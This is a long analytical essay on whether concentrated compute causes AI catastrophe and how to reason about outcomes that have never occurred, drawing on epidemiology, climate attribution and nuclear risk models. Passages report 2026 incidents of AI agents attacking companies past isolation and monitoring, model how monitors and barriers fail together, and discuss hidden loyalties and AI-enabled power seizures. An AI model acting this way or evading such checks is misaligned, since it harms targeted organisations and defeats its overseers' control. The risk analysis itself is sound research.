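The paper discusses three dangers. Leaders could build AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trust, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better at tasks such as strategy and hacking. Compute concentration bears most directly on exclusive access. If only one company can train such a model, nobody else has anything comparable to defend with. Hidden loyalties need less concentration, because a medium-sized supplier could hide one in a military system even if many companies were building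 equally good models.

Using AI to seize power would be misuse, but it need not kill many people. Whether it counted as a catastrophe here would depend on how much damage the new rulers did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a broader category for power centralisation that includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One comment in it warns that established companies could use their control of compute to put pressure on new ones. Both harms could be serious without a coup attempt.

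The argument that exclusive access could lead to a coup is plausible, but no one has observed such a coup. Besides chips, a group would need AI that can replace the people it would otherwise depend on, and it would have to get that AI into positions of power before others react. Concentrated compute is at most one part of a sufficient set of conditions, and some routes to a coup don't require it.

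### A few rivals racing

Concentration could also lead a few companies or states to race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing as a factor that worsens AI's risks, because hurried developers have less time for caution and alignment research and are less likely to notice signs of danger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race between major powers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would substantially increase catastrophic risks, and that international cooperation would bring most of the same benefits more safely.

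Some evidence suggests that competition affects developers' decisions. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 as it did partly because of pressure from rivals, since a larger model would have taken too long. This explanation concerns product timing and doesn't show that OpenAI neglected safety. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that a developer can hold back a model despite competition.

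An AI race doesn't require concentrated compute. A company with no rivals has nobody to race, and twenty evenly matched companies might race harder than two. How close the rivals are and what they think the winner will get probably matter more than concentration. Pilz and colleagues note that where AI systems compete directly, as in trading, even a small lead can bring disproportionate rewards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning a race to AGI would let the winner dominate everyone else. If they are right, there is less reason to race, and exclusive access to the best AI is less likely to give anyone lasting control.

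### Fewer companies to watch

Some compute governance researchers see an advantage in having few large developers. Since the developers that invest the most tend to reach new capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing them would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Governments could require these developers to test their models and warn others about coming capabilities. The developers could also use their best models to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. That would help less in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

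*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues against wide access. If terrorists and rogue states can get powerful AI, more people can misuse it. Wide access to AI that helps with AI research would also let more groups build advanced systems, which would make it harder for everyone to agree on a pause. Concentration could therefore lower the risks of both misuse and loss of control, and could make a race easier to stop.

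When there are only a few developers, a government can find them easily but may still struggle to control them. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that market concentration can give a small number of technology companies a great deal of power over AI. A government that depends on one company's models may be reluctant to punish that company. Having few developers helps most when the government is competent and independent of them, which is also when the danger of a seizure of power is probably smaller.

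### When everyone relies on the same model

The same report describes another danger. If banks, hospitals and other critical services all use the same few AI models, a fault in one model can affect all of them at once, without anyone acting out of ambition or haste.

Suppose ten hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. On average, 0.1 hospitals a day have a failure. If all ten use the same model, the average is still 0.1, but either no hospital has a failure or all ten do. The chance of all ten failing on the same day rises from practically zero to 1%. This matters for catastrophe because ten failures on the same day can be far worse than ten on different days, when patients can go to another hospital.

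Here the concentration is in the models people use, and concentrated compute is only one of its causes. Ten thousand organisations could all choose the same free model even if chip ownership were widely spread. Hospitals could reduce the danger by keeping a different model in reserve, without changing who owns the compute.

### Does concentration raise or lower the total risk?

Concentration seems likely to lower some risks and raise others. In a hypothetical decade when many companies can train the most advanced models, the chance of a catastrophic attack by outsiders is 10% and the chance that a small group seizes power is 1%. If only three companies could train them in that decade, both chances would be 4%.

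The total risk, weighted by severity, is the chance of an attack plus w times the chance of a seizure of power, where w is how bad a seizure of power would be relative to an attack. If a seizure of power would be twice as bad, w is 2.

| Weight on a seizure of power | Many companies | Three companies | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Three companies |
| w = 2 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Neither |
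| w = 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 4 + 12 = 16 | Many companies |

Two people could agree on how likely concentration is to lead to dictatorship and still disagree about whether concentration is dangerous. One might think the dictatorship would be bad but eventually end, while the other expects AI to let it last for centuries. No experiment can settle how much worse the longer dictatorship would be.

Nobody has measured the probabilities either, so the real dispute has more unknowns than the example. Including loss of control would add more uncertainty, since racing might raise that risk while easier coordination lowers it. Even if concentration raises the chance of a seizure of power, it does not follow that it raises the chance of catastrophe overall.

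Past trends would not show whether concentration causes catastrophe. The high cost of developing leading models keeps most competitors out, which contributes to concentration, and the same spending produces more capable models. If AI incidents became more serious as concentration grew, rising investment could therefore explain both, and concentration itself might have contributed nothing.

### What would "reducing concentration" mean?

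If the concentration of compute is a cause of catastrophe, changing it would change the probability of catastrophe. But there are many ways to change it, and they have different effects.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with body weight, as Hernán and Taubman explained in *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008). People can lose weight by exercising, dieting or taking up smoking, and these methods can have different effects on life expectancy. This makes weight loss an ill-defined intervention, and its effect on life expectancy has no single answer until someone specifies the method.

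"Reduce compute concentration" is at least as vague. A government could break up the companies that own both clouds and AI developers, subsidise rivals so that more companies can afford large training runs, or encourage developers to release their weights. The effects in this table are rough guesses.

| Policy | Who holds the compute | Misuse by outsiders | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break up large companies | More owners, but perhaps the same users | Little change | Perhaps less likely, if owners can cut off a dangerous user |
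| Subsidise rivals | More developers with large fleets | Somewhat more likely | Less likely if the rivals are really independent |
| Release weights | Little immediate change | More likely, and hard to reverse | Less likely if the leaders keep nothing much better for themselves |

Releasing a model's weights spreads capabilities without changing who has the chips. People often describe it as a remedy for concentration, and it may reduce the concentration of capabilities. But if misuse increased after a release, it would be because attackers had the model, and the distribution of compute could be unchanged.

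This is a problem on Woodward's account of causation, under which a factor causes an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome, provided that the means of changing it doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Subsidies fail this condition too, because they may increase total compute and speed up AI development. A break-up might come close to meeting it, but the result would still depend on which companies the government split and who bought the parts.

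A vague causal claim can still be useful if the different ways of changing the factor all push the outcome in the same direction. For example, we can say that poverty makes people ill without specifying how they became poor. Concentration may roughly meet this condition for the chance of a seizure of power, since all the policies in the table could weaken one group's exclusive hold on advanced AI. But it doesn't meet the condition for catastrophe in general, because the policies differ too much in their effects on misuse.

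Training compute is better defined, because a regulator could at least set a limit in FLOP. But a limit on final training runs alone might push developers towards more experiments and better post-training, while a limit on all their compute would also restrict how many copies of a model they could run.

It makes more sense to ask about particular changes. One can ask whether releasing the weights of a model that can help make a virus would raise the risk of an epidemic, or whether a seizure of power would be less likely if two independent companies, instead of one, had AI that could replace an army's officers. Both questions have answers, even if nobody knows them yet. Wider access to AI could raise the first risk and lower the second, and neither result would show whether concentration as such causes catastrophe.

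## What can be inferred about an outcome that has never happened?

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has yet contributed to a catastrophe with mass casualties, so nobody can learn what raises the risk by comparing years with a catastrophe to years without one. The absence of catastrophes is some evidence that the risk is low, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Four quiet years

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four years ago. Suppose that an AI catastrophe had the same probability p in each of those years, and that the years were independent. The probability of n years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a quiet record becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

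(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four years without the outcome, the upper limit on the annual probability is about 53%. Few people would estimate the risk to be anywhere near that limit, but the four-year record doesn't rule it out. Anyone who believes the risk is small must therefore have reasons other than that record.

For longer records, p is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular disaster can rule out only a risk above about 1%. By the same rule, ruling out an annual risk of AI catastrophe above 1% would take about 300 years without one.

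Even the 53% holds only if the risk stayed the same every year, which is hard to believe when the models changed so much. If the risk doubled every year, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 87% for the fourth year. The limit is higher because the early years, when models were weaker, are poor evidence about the latest year.

Developers can get a much larger sample by counting test runs instead of years. If a model completes 3,000 runs without an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is 1 in 1,000 per run. But a developer who runs the model a million times a day could still have up to 1,000 incidents a day, even if the tests match real use perfectly.

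It is also a mistake to treat these limits as estimates. Suppose a safety team watches 300 runs and sees neither of two kinds of failure. The rule gives a limit of 1% for each kind. Adding these gives 2% for the two together, but applying the rule directly to both kinds together gives 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits by adding them compounds their pessimism and can make comparisons between options incoherent.

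The alternative is Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior (a statement of how plausible each value of p was before the data) and updates it. If the prior treats every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the average estimate falls from 50% to about 17% after four years without the outcome. Another common prior for expressing ignorance gives 10%. A prior that averages 1%, held as firmly as if it came from a century of records, gives 0.96%.

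*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all available knowledge into the prior, because supposedly neutral priors can conflict and deliberately cautious limits can lead to bad decisions. This is good advice for a surgeon, who knows a lot about similar operations. But with AI, people mostly disagree about the prior itself, and four years of data hardly change it.

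### A cause too weak to see

Suppose that a dangerous capability doubles the annual probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. This would raise the probability of at least one catastrophe in a century from 63% to 87%, but the increase would be almost impossible to detect by comparing years with the capability and years without it.

The number of years needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²,

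where p0 and p1 are the annual probabilities without and with the capability. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With probabilities of 1% and 2%, n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 years in each group. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the comparison would take about 23,500 years in each group.

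With ten years in each group, there is a 74% chance that neither group contains a catastrophe. The data would then show no difference between the groups, even though the capability had doubled the risk. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill complained that people far too often deduce "no difference" from "no significant difference". This mistake is especially easy to make with rare catastrophes.

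More years of observation would not fully solve the problem either, because there is only one world, and the years with the capability all come after the years without it. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the number of people with laboratory training, could explain a difference in outcomes.

### Methods that need at least one case

Medical researchers can study a rare disease without following thousands of people for decades. In a case-control study, they compare the past exposures of people who already have the disease with those of similar people who don't. This takes far fewer people, but it is impossible without any cases.

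Political scientists study wars in a similar way. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, consider outcomes that are dozens to thousands of times less common than their absence. They show that logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how a factor changes the odds of an event, can sharply underestimate the probability of such events, and they offer corrections. They also object that researchers collect data inefficiently. *ReLogit*, which presents software for their methods, notes that studies of war have used more than a quarter of a million pairs of countries, of which only a few were at war. It is more efficient to take all the wars and a sample of the peaceful pairs, then correct for the sampling. This approach still requires at least one war, so it can't be applied to an outcome that has never happened.

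Without any events, logistic regression fits the data best by making the probability as close to zero as possible for every case, so the data can't determine a factor's effect. A related problem, called separation, arises when there are a few events but one factor predicts them perfectly. If the only three catastrophes had all involved very large training runs, the estimated effect of large runs would be infinite.

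Allison's *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* recommends penalised likelihood for such data, a method that pulls extreme estimates back to finite values. The method still produces an estimate when there are no events at all, but that estimate is worthless. For a simple comparison of two groups, the best-known version is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. Suppose there have been four years with a capability and 40 without it, and no catastrophe in any of them. The odds of a catastrophe are then 0.5 to 4.5 with the capability and 0.5 to 40.5 without it, so the method estimates that the capability multiplies the odds by nine, purely because there were fewer years with it than without it.

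### Survivors and incomplete records

Some catastrophes leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic shadow* argues that we therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the AI company.)

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a toy model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe and Q the probability that observers survive it. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Catastrophes strike 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those, as well as on the 500 lucky planets. So of the 550 planets with anyone left, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. A historian who took this figure as the risk would be wrong by a factor of

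(1 − P + PQ) / Q = 5.5.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies the same reasoning to events that could destroy the whole planet. Life has survived on Earth for nearly 4 billion years, but no one would be here to observe this if it hadn't.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. One way to resist the argument for the bias is to treat survival itself as evidence. In the toy model, 500 of the 550 surviving planets have a quiet record, so someone who takes their own existence for granted will think a quiet record was 91% likely and see it as weak evidence of safety. Someone who treats their survival as evidence will instead ask how likely they were to be alive and have a quiet record. That probability is 50%, the same as for an observer watching safely from elsewhere, so the record needs no correction.

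The dispute hardly affects the catastrophes at issue here. An attack that killed a hundred million people would leave almost 99% of humanity alive to record it. Because Q is so close to 1, the correction factor is too. The argument matters for human extinction, but it gives no reason to think that mass-casualty AI disasters have happened unnoticed.

Incomplete records are a more ordinary problem. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of temperatures in the Indian city of Bikaner. About 30% of the measurements from the 1970s are missing, while the recent record is nearly complete. Hot days that weren't recorded can't be counted, so extreme heat appears to have become 1.4 times as common (100/70) even if nothing has changed. Counts of AI incidents probably have the same fault. Anthropic, for example, found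 its models' attacks on real companies only when it searched old test runs. If other developers start searching, the number of known incidents will rise whether or not their models are getting more dangerous.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

If direct comparison is impossible, the evidence has to be indirect. Epidemiologists often organise such evidence using nine "viewpoints" that Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding whether an association is causal. Hill did not want to discuss the meaning of "cause", but he thought the decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the harm occurred. That is close to the definition of a cause used here.

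The table applies his viewpoints to the claim that AI models above a certain capability level raise the risk of a catastrophic biological attack.

| Viewpoint | What it asks | Can the claim meet it without any attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm after exposure? | No |
| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | Only for substitutes, such as laboratory tasks |
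| Specificity | Does the excess appear in one kind of harm and not in others? | No |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the harm? | Yes, but trivially |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Only for substitutes |
| Plausibility | Could a known process connect the two? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit the other known facts? | Yes |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Only for substitutes |
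| Analogy | Have similar exposures done similar harm? | Yes |

Hill put strength of association first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers, and any other explanation would have to involve something so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily have noticed it. There is no comparable evidence for AI. Most of the viewpoints that the claim can fully meet are ones Hill treated with caution. He was convinced that we cannot demand plausibility, because it depends on what people know at the time. He mentions a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on vermin, but lice do spread typhus.

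An argument from analogy also depends on the comparison chosen. Hill thought that slighter evidence would be enough against a drug or virus similar to thalidomide or rubella, which were known to harm unborn children. It is much less clear what a capable AI model is similar to. People who are worried might compare it to a patient expert who will advise anyone, while people who aren't might compare it to the internet, which made a lot of dangerous knowledge widely available without causing a wave of epidemics.

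Coherence is more informative because it rules out the strongest versions of the claim. If AI made biological attacks easy for anyone who wanted to carry one out, we would probably have seen attempts by now. The lack of observed attempts is consistent with either a modest increase in a small risk or no increase.

Substitutes help with some of the other viewpoints. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues is an experiment on laboratory tasks, but it tested only one generation of models, so it can't show a gradient. Consistency is poor so far, since AI helped novices greatly with computer-based biology tasks but had a small and uncertain effect in laboratory work.

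Hill said that none of the viewpoints was essential, so the gaps in the table do not refute the claim. But he meant the viewpoints for judging an association that researchers had already observed and that chance was unlikely to explain. Nobody has observed an association between AI capabilities and biological catastrophes, so meeting four of the nine is much weaker evidence here than it would be for a suspected industrial poison.

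### A mechanism, a difference or both

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard in 2007. According to *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022), their thesis is that we can establish a causal claim only if we can establish both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism linking them is responsible for that difference. The thesis requires both because a correlation might come from a common cause, and a mechanism might be too weak to matter or might be cancelled out by another.

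One of Hill's examples is a good objection. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, sixteen died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one death would have been expected at national rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death would have been expected. Deaths from other causes were about normal. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, and no one who started work after that year developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible or how it worked, but Hill thought hardly anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

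*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) calls the view behind this judgement the "black box stance": epidemiologists can and should infer causes without worrying about mechanisms. Defenders of the thesis could reply that there was some evidence of a mechanism, because everyone knew that inhaled substances can cause cancer. That may be true, but counting such general knowledge as evidence of a mechanism makes the thesis much less demanding.

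Illari argues in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis is ambiguous on such points, including which mechanism we need evidence of and how much evidence is enough. She also distinguishes evidence about a mechanism from evidence of a mechanistic type. A randomised trial, for example, can be evidence about a mechanism even though it is not an observation of the mechanism's parts.

AI misuse is the reverse of the nickel refinery case. Many mechanisms have been proposed, some in detail, but nobody has observed a difference in the number of catastrophes. On the Russo-Williamson thesis, the claim that AI capabilities raise the risk of catastrophe is therefore not established. Nor is it established on the black box stance, which dispenses with the mechanism and relies wholly on the observed difference. Illari's distinction allows the more limited conclusion that trials on novices can show that one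 link in the mechanism makes a difference, namely that AI advice changes how well people do certain tasks. Whether that difference affects the number of catastrophes is a separate question, and in a famous medical trial the answer to a similar question was a bad surprise.

### The drugs that improved the test result

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats, and they are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

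The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusually clear test. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 (75%) whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo. So the treatment had worked for everyone in the comparison, judged by their heartbeats.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebos (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. The final count was no better. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

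The extra beats were a surrogate outcome for death. A treatment can affect the real outcome through the surrogate, but also in other ways:

total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect by all other routes.

A trial that measures only the surrogate gives no information about how the treatment affects the outcome in other ways. In CAST, those other effects were harmful and outweighed any good the drugs did by suppressing the beats.

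In an uplift trial, the surrogate is the number of tasks that people complete, and the second term could have either sign. An AI model may encourage more people to attempt an attack, but it may also help researchers detect an outbreak or design a vaccine. An uplift trial could therefore give too high or too low an estimate of the harm from releasing a model, and in principle even the wrong sign.

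The CAST result applies even more directly when a developer tries to make a model safer by lowering its score on a test. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data, and the model's score on a dangerous biology test falls. A malicious user might just give the model the papers, or might switch to a rival's model that nobody monitors, while honest virologists lose a useful tool. In either case, the test result would improve while the risk stayed the same or grew. This example is hypothetical, but the danger from the heart drugs was also hypothetical until researchers counted the deaths.

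Doctors can learn which surrogates to trust, as they did with LDL cholesterol, because some trials measure both the surrogate and the real outcome. No one can check an AI test against catastrophes this way. Cybersecurity allows a partial check because real break-ins are common enough to compare with models' scores on hacking tests. A test that failed to predict ordinary break-ins would be a poor guide to catastrophic ones, but a test that did predict them might still fail to predict catastrophes.

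### How a single heatwave can have a cause

Climate scientists also have just one Earth and study very rare events. They can still say how much human emissions contributed to a particular heatwave because they have climate models that they can run with and without those emissions.

*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method using the European heatwave of 2003. The researchers define the event as a summer at least 1.6°C hotter than normal on average across Europe. They then run a climate model many times under actual conditions, including human emissions, and many times without those emissions. The share of simulated summers that reach the threshold in each set gives the event's probability with emissions (p1) and without them (p0).

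The two sets of simulations gave wide ranges for p1 and p0, from which Hannart and colleagues picked p1 = 0.008 and p0 = 0.0008 as an illustration. With these values, the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.0008/0.008, or 0.9, and the probability of sufficiency is 0.0072, so emissions were very likely necessary for the heatwave but far from sufficient.

The answer depends on whether we ask about a heatwave in 2003 in particular or about at least one such heatwave in 200 years. Over 200 years, the probabilities become about 0.80 with emissions and 0.14 without. Emissions are then likely to be both necessary and sufficient, with a probability of about 0.8 for each. This calculation assumes that the climate stayed the same throughout, which Hannart and colleagues admit is unrealistic. But the principle also applies to AI, where a capability might add very little to the probability of a catastrophe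 in any one year and still make one likely over a century.

Not everyone accepts such claims about single events. Pielke's *Weather Attribution Alchemy*, which is critical of the field, quotes the United Nations' climate panel as saying that scientists "cannot answer directly" whether climate change caused a particular event, because extremes also occur naturally and have a mix of causes. Hannart and colleagues had already argued that this kind of caution can go too far, because it assumes that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient. If the heatwave would very probably not have happened without the emissions, it is reasonable to say that the emissions caused it, in the sense that they were necessary.

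### What climate science has and AI research lacks

The method depends on reliable climate models, which van Oldenborgh and colleagues test thoroughly before trusting. They want at least 50 years of observations, preferably more than 100. They then check whether a model can represent the kind of event at all, whether its simulated extremes statistically match the observed ones, and whether the right weather produces them. For small-scale extremes, these checks often eliminate half the models. One family of models produced desert temperatures well above 70°C. No model was good enough for the 2017 floods in Sri Lanka, so the scientists did not complete an attribution.

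AI researchers could not start on these checks for a model of catastrophe, because they have no long record to compare it with and nothing like the laws of physics to build it from. No equation predicts how many people will decide to start an epidemic, or what an AI agent will do when it finds an open connection.

Climate scientists can also learn about the rarest events from milder ones. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, the rainfall was so extreme that they could say only that a given weather station should see that much rain less than once in 9,000 years. But 13 stations along the coast had each recorded more than 80 years of ordinary storms, from which the scientists estimated that extreme rainfall had become 18% more intense (95% interval 11 to 25%). This works because mild and extreme storms are on the same scale. It is far from clear that this is true of a deleted database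 and the paralysis of a country's hospitals, or that we can estimate the likelihood of one from the other.

Some climate scientists use a method that relies on observations alone, which is faster than running simulations. It tests, roughly, whether past emissions improve predictions of the weather. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) supports this method but recommends combining it with simulations, since agreement between different methods justifies more confidence. Methods based on observations can't be used for AI catastrophes, because they require the outcome to vary and the number of AI catastrophes has been zero every year.

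Even in climate science, the method works best for the weather itself. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues find it much harder to attribute the resulting deaths and damage, because these also depend on how exposed and vulnerable people are, which changes with behaviour and policy. Whether an AI catastrophe happened would itself depend on behaviour and policy, including the attacker's choices in misuse and the operators' choices in loss of control.

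## Can near misses and risk models supply the missing evidence?

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, because catastrophic reactor failures were too rare for them to estimate the probability from past cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study (1975) broke catastrophic failure down into smaller, observable failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, and take it as an inspiration for modelling AI risks.

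### Three barriers

Suppose an AI agent tries to attack a company's computers during a test. The attack succeeds only if the agent gets past three barriers: a blocked internet connection, a monitor that stops suspicious runs, and the company's own defences. Each barrier independently fails one time in ten.

An event tree starts with the attempt and branches at each barrier, depending on whether it holds. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the blocked connection, 10 of those also get past the monitor, and 1 gets past the company's defences. The probability that an attempt succeeds is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

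A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the successful attack back to the failures that could have produced it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives. Engineers use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to produce the outcome. In this example, the only minimal cut set is the failure of all three barriers. When a tree has several, each failure in them resembles one of Mackie's INUS conditions, because it is a necessary part of one sufficient combination among others.

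Now suppose that all three barriers rely on the same piece of software, and that there is a 0.02 probability that a flaw in it defeats them all at once. The probability of a successful attack becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021.

The fault tree now has a second minimal cut set, which contains only the flaw. The risk is about 21 times as high as before, and the flaw accounts for about 95% of it. Making the monitor ten times as reliable would now cut the risk by only about 4%, compared with 90% without the flaw.

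Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this. Each would fail about 12% of the time instead of 10%, and multiplying the three rates would give about 0.0016, 13 times too low.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's incidents, where people wrongly believed the models were offline and so had less reason to limit or watch them.

### Scoring a near miss

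The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses this kind of reasoning to learn from accidents that didn't happen. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, a precursor is an actual event that took a reactor part of the way to an accident. Analysts score it by the conditional probability of core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel, given what had already failed:

score = P(core damage | the failures that occurred).

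The same method works for the three barriers, with a successful attack in place of core damage. Suppose the agent gets past the blocked connection and the monitor, but the company's defences stop it. If the barriers are independent, the score is 0.1, because only one more barrier had to fail for the attack to succeed. The score should be much higher if the first two barriers failed because of the flawed software and the company escaped only because it happened to install an update that morning. Analysts therefore have to find out why the barriers failed as well as how many did.

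These scores use information that a count of catastrophes leaves out. If a year contains three near misses with scores of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, they add up to 0.111 expected catastrophes, even though none occurred. A year without near misses would have the same count of catastrophes but would be much more reassuring.

### What was left to stop the 2026 incidents?

To score the Hugging Face breach in this way, an analyst would treat OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of its agents as failed, then estimate the chance that everything else preventing mass casualties would have failed too. Everything else is hard to list, but the agents would at least have had to continue after achieving their goal, reach systems on which people's lives depend, and keep people from stopping them.

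Suppose these are the only three barriers left and they are independent. An analyst who thinks each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing would get a score of 1 in a million, while an analyst who thinks each has a 1 in 3 chance would get 1 in 27. Their scores would differ by a factor of about 37,000, even if they agreed on every fact in METR's investigation.

Nuclear analysts can narrow such disagreements because they know what equipment a reactor contains and can observe how often pumps and valves fail. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a comparable risk model for AI. Jackson and colleagues argue that the classical methods assume people can identify most ways of failing in advance, an assumption poorly suited to language models in open-ended environments. They also say that near misses in AI are poorly documented. Touzet and colleagues add that developers don't assemble AI models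 from parts they have designed and understood, so they have no complete blueprint for predicting a model's behaviour. An agent's reluctance to do harm is a kind of barrier, but its failure rate is unknown, and the next round of training could change that reluctance.

Others think the classical methods can be adapted. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a version in which assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, trace how these could lead to harm, and sort the likelihood and severity of that harm into broad bands. Jackson and colleagues consider this approach robust and defensible. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call it systematic but warn that assessors may be overwhelmed by the number of scenarios to choose from.

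Broad bands might be enough to rank the 2026 incidents, but assessors would have to assign them mostly by judgement, because there are no failure records to base them on. Scores for a less severe outcome, such as a break-in at a second company, would be more credible because the barriers would be easier to list and security firms could test some of them.

### A risk model in six steps

Murray and colleagues estimate how much harm AI could add to a particular kind of attack, using a six-step method that doesn't start from near misses.

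An analyst first chooses a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The analyst then divides the risk into four factors, much as in the earlier formula for misuse: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage done by a successful attack. Next, the analyst estimates these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.

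The fourth step is to choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on standard tests. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score. They use a version of the Delphi method, giving their estimates, discussing one another's answers, and then estimating again. They also give a range for each estimate.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. The results give the probability of different amounts of damage, for example a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in a year.

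The factors are worth separating because modest increases in each multiply together, as they do across the stages of an attack. If AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack by 20% each, and the success rate by 50%, the expected damage would be about 2.6 times as high.

Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays the same, the model is wrong somewhere, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. Checking predictions this way works well for common cybercrime, but it can't help with an outcome that nobody expects in most years.

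### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide the attacks into stages, and two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do every task in both tests. All four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. It helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

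The nine cybersecurity experts in the Delphi study covered only one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but the models often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage. Their estimates also had less uncertainty than the humans'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

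The "seven of nine" figure counts scenarios in which people and language models expected AI to increase the harm, not observed increases. The two scenarios without an expected increase are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that the estimators did not just assume that AI makes every attack worse. But the claim that AI causes additional harm enters the model through the experts' answers at the fifth step, and simulation cannot correct those answers if they are wrong. Experts have been wrong about uplift before. Parry and colleagues' respondents, for example, predicted a success rate about five times what novices with AI achieved in the laboratory.

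### Seeing a large training run and ordering one

In a Bayesian network, an arrow from one factor to another means the probability of the second depends on the first. Jackson and colleagues describe a network for cybersecurity that some of them had proposed earlier. It estimates whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes defences as well as attacks, and its users can update it with new test results and incidents.

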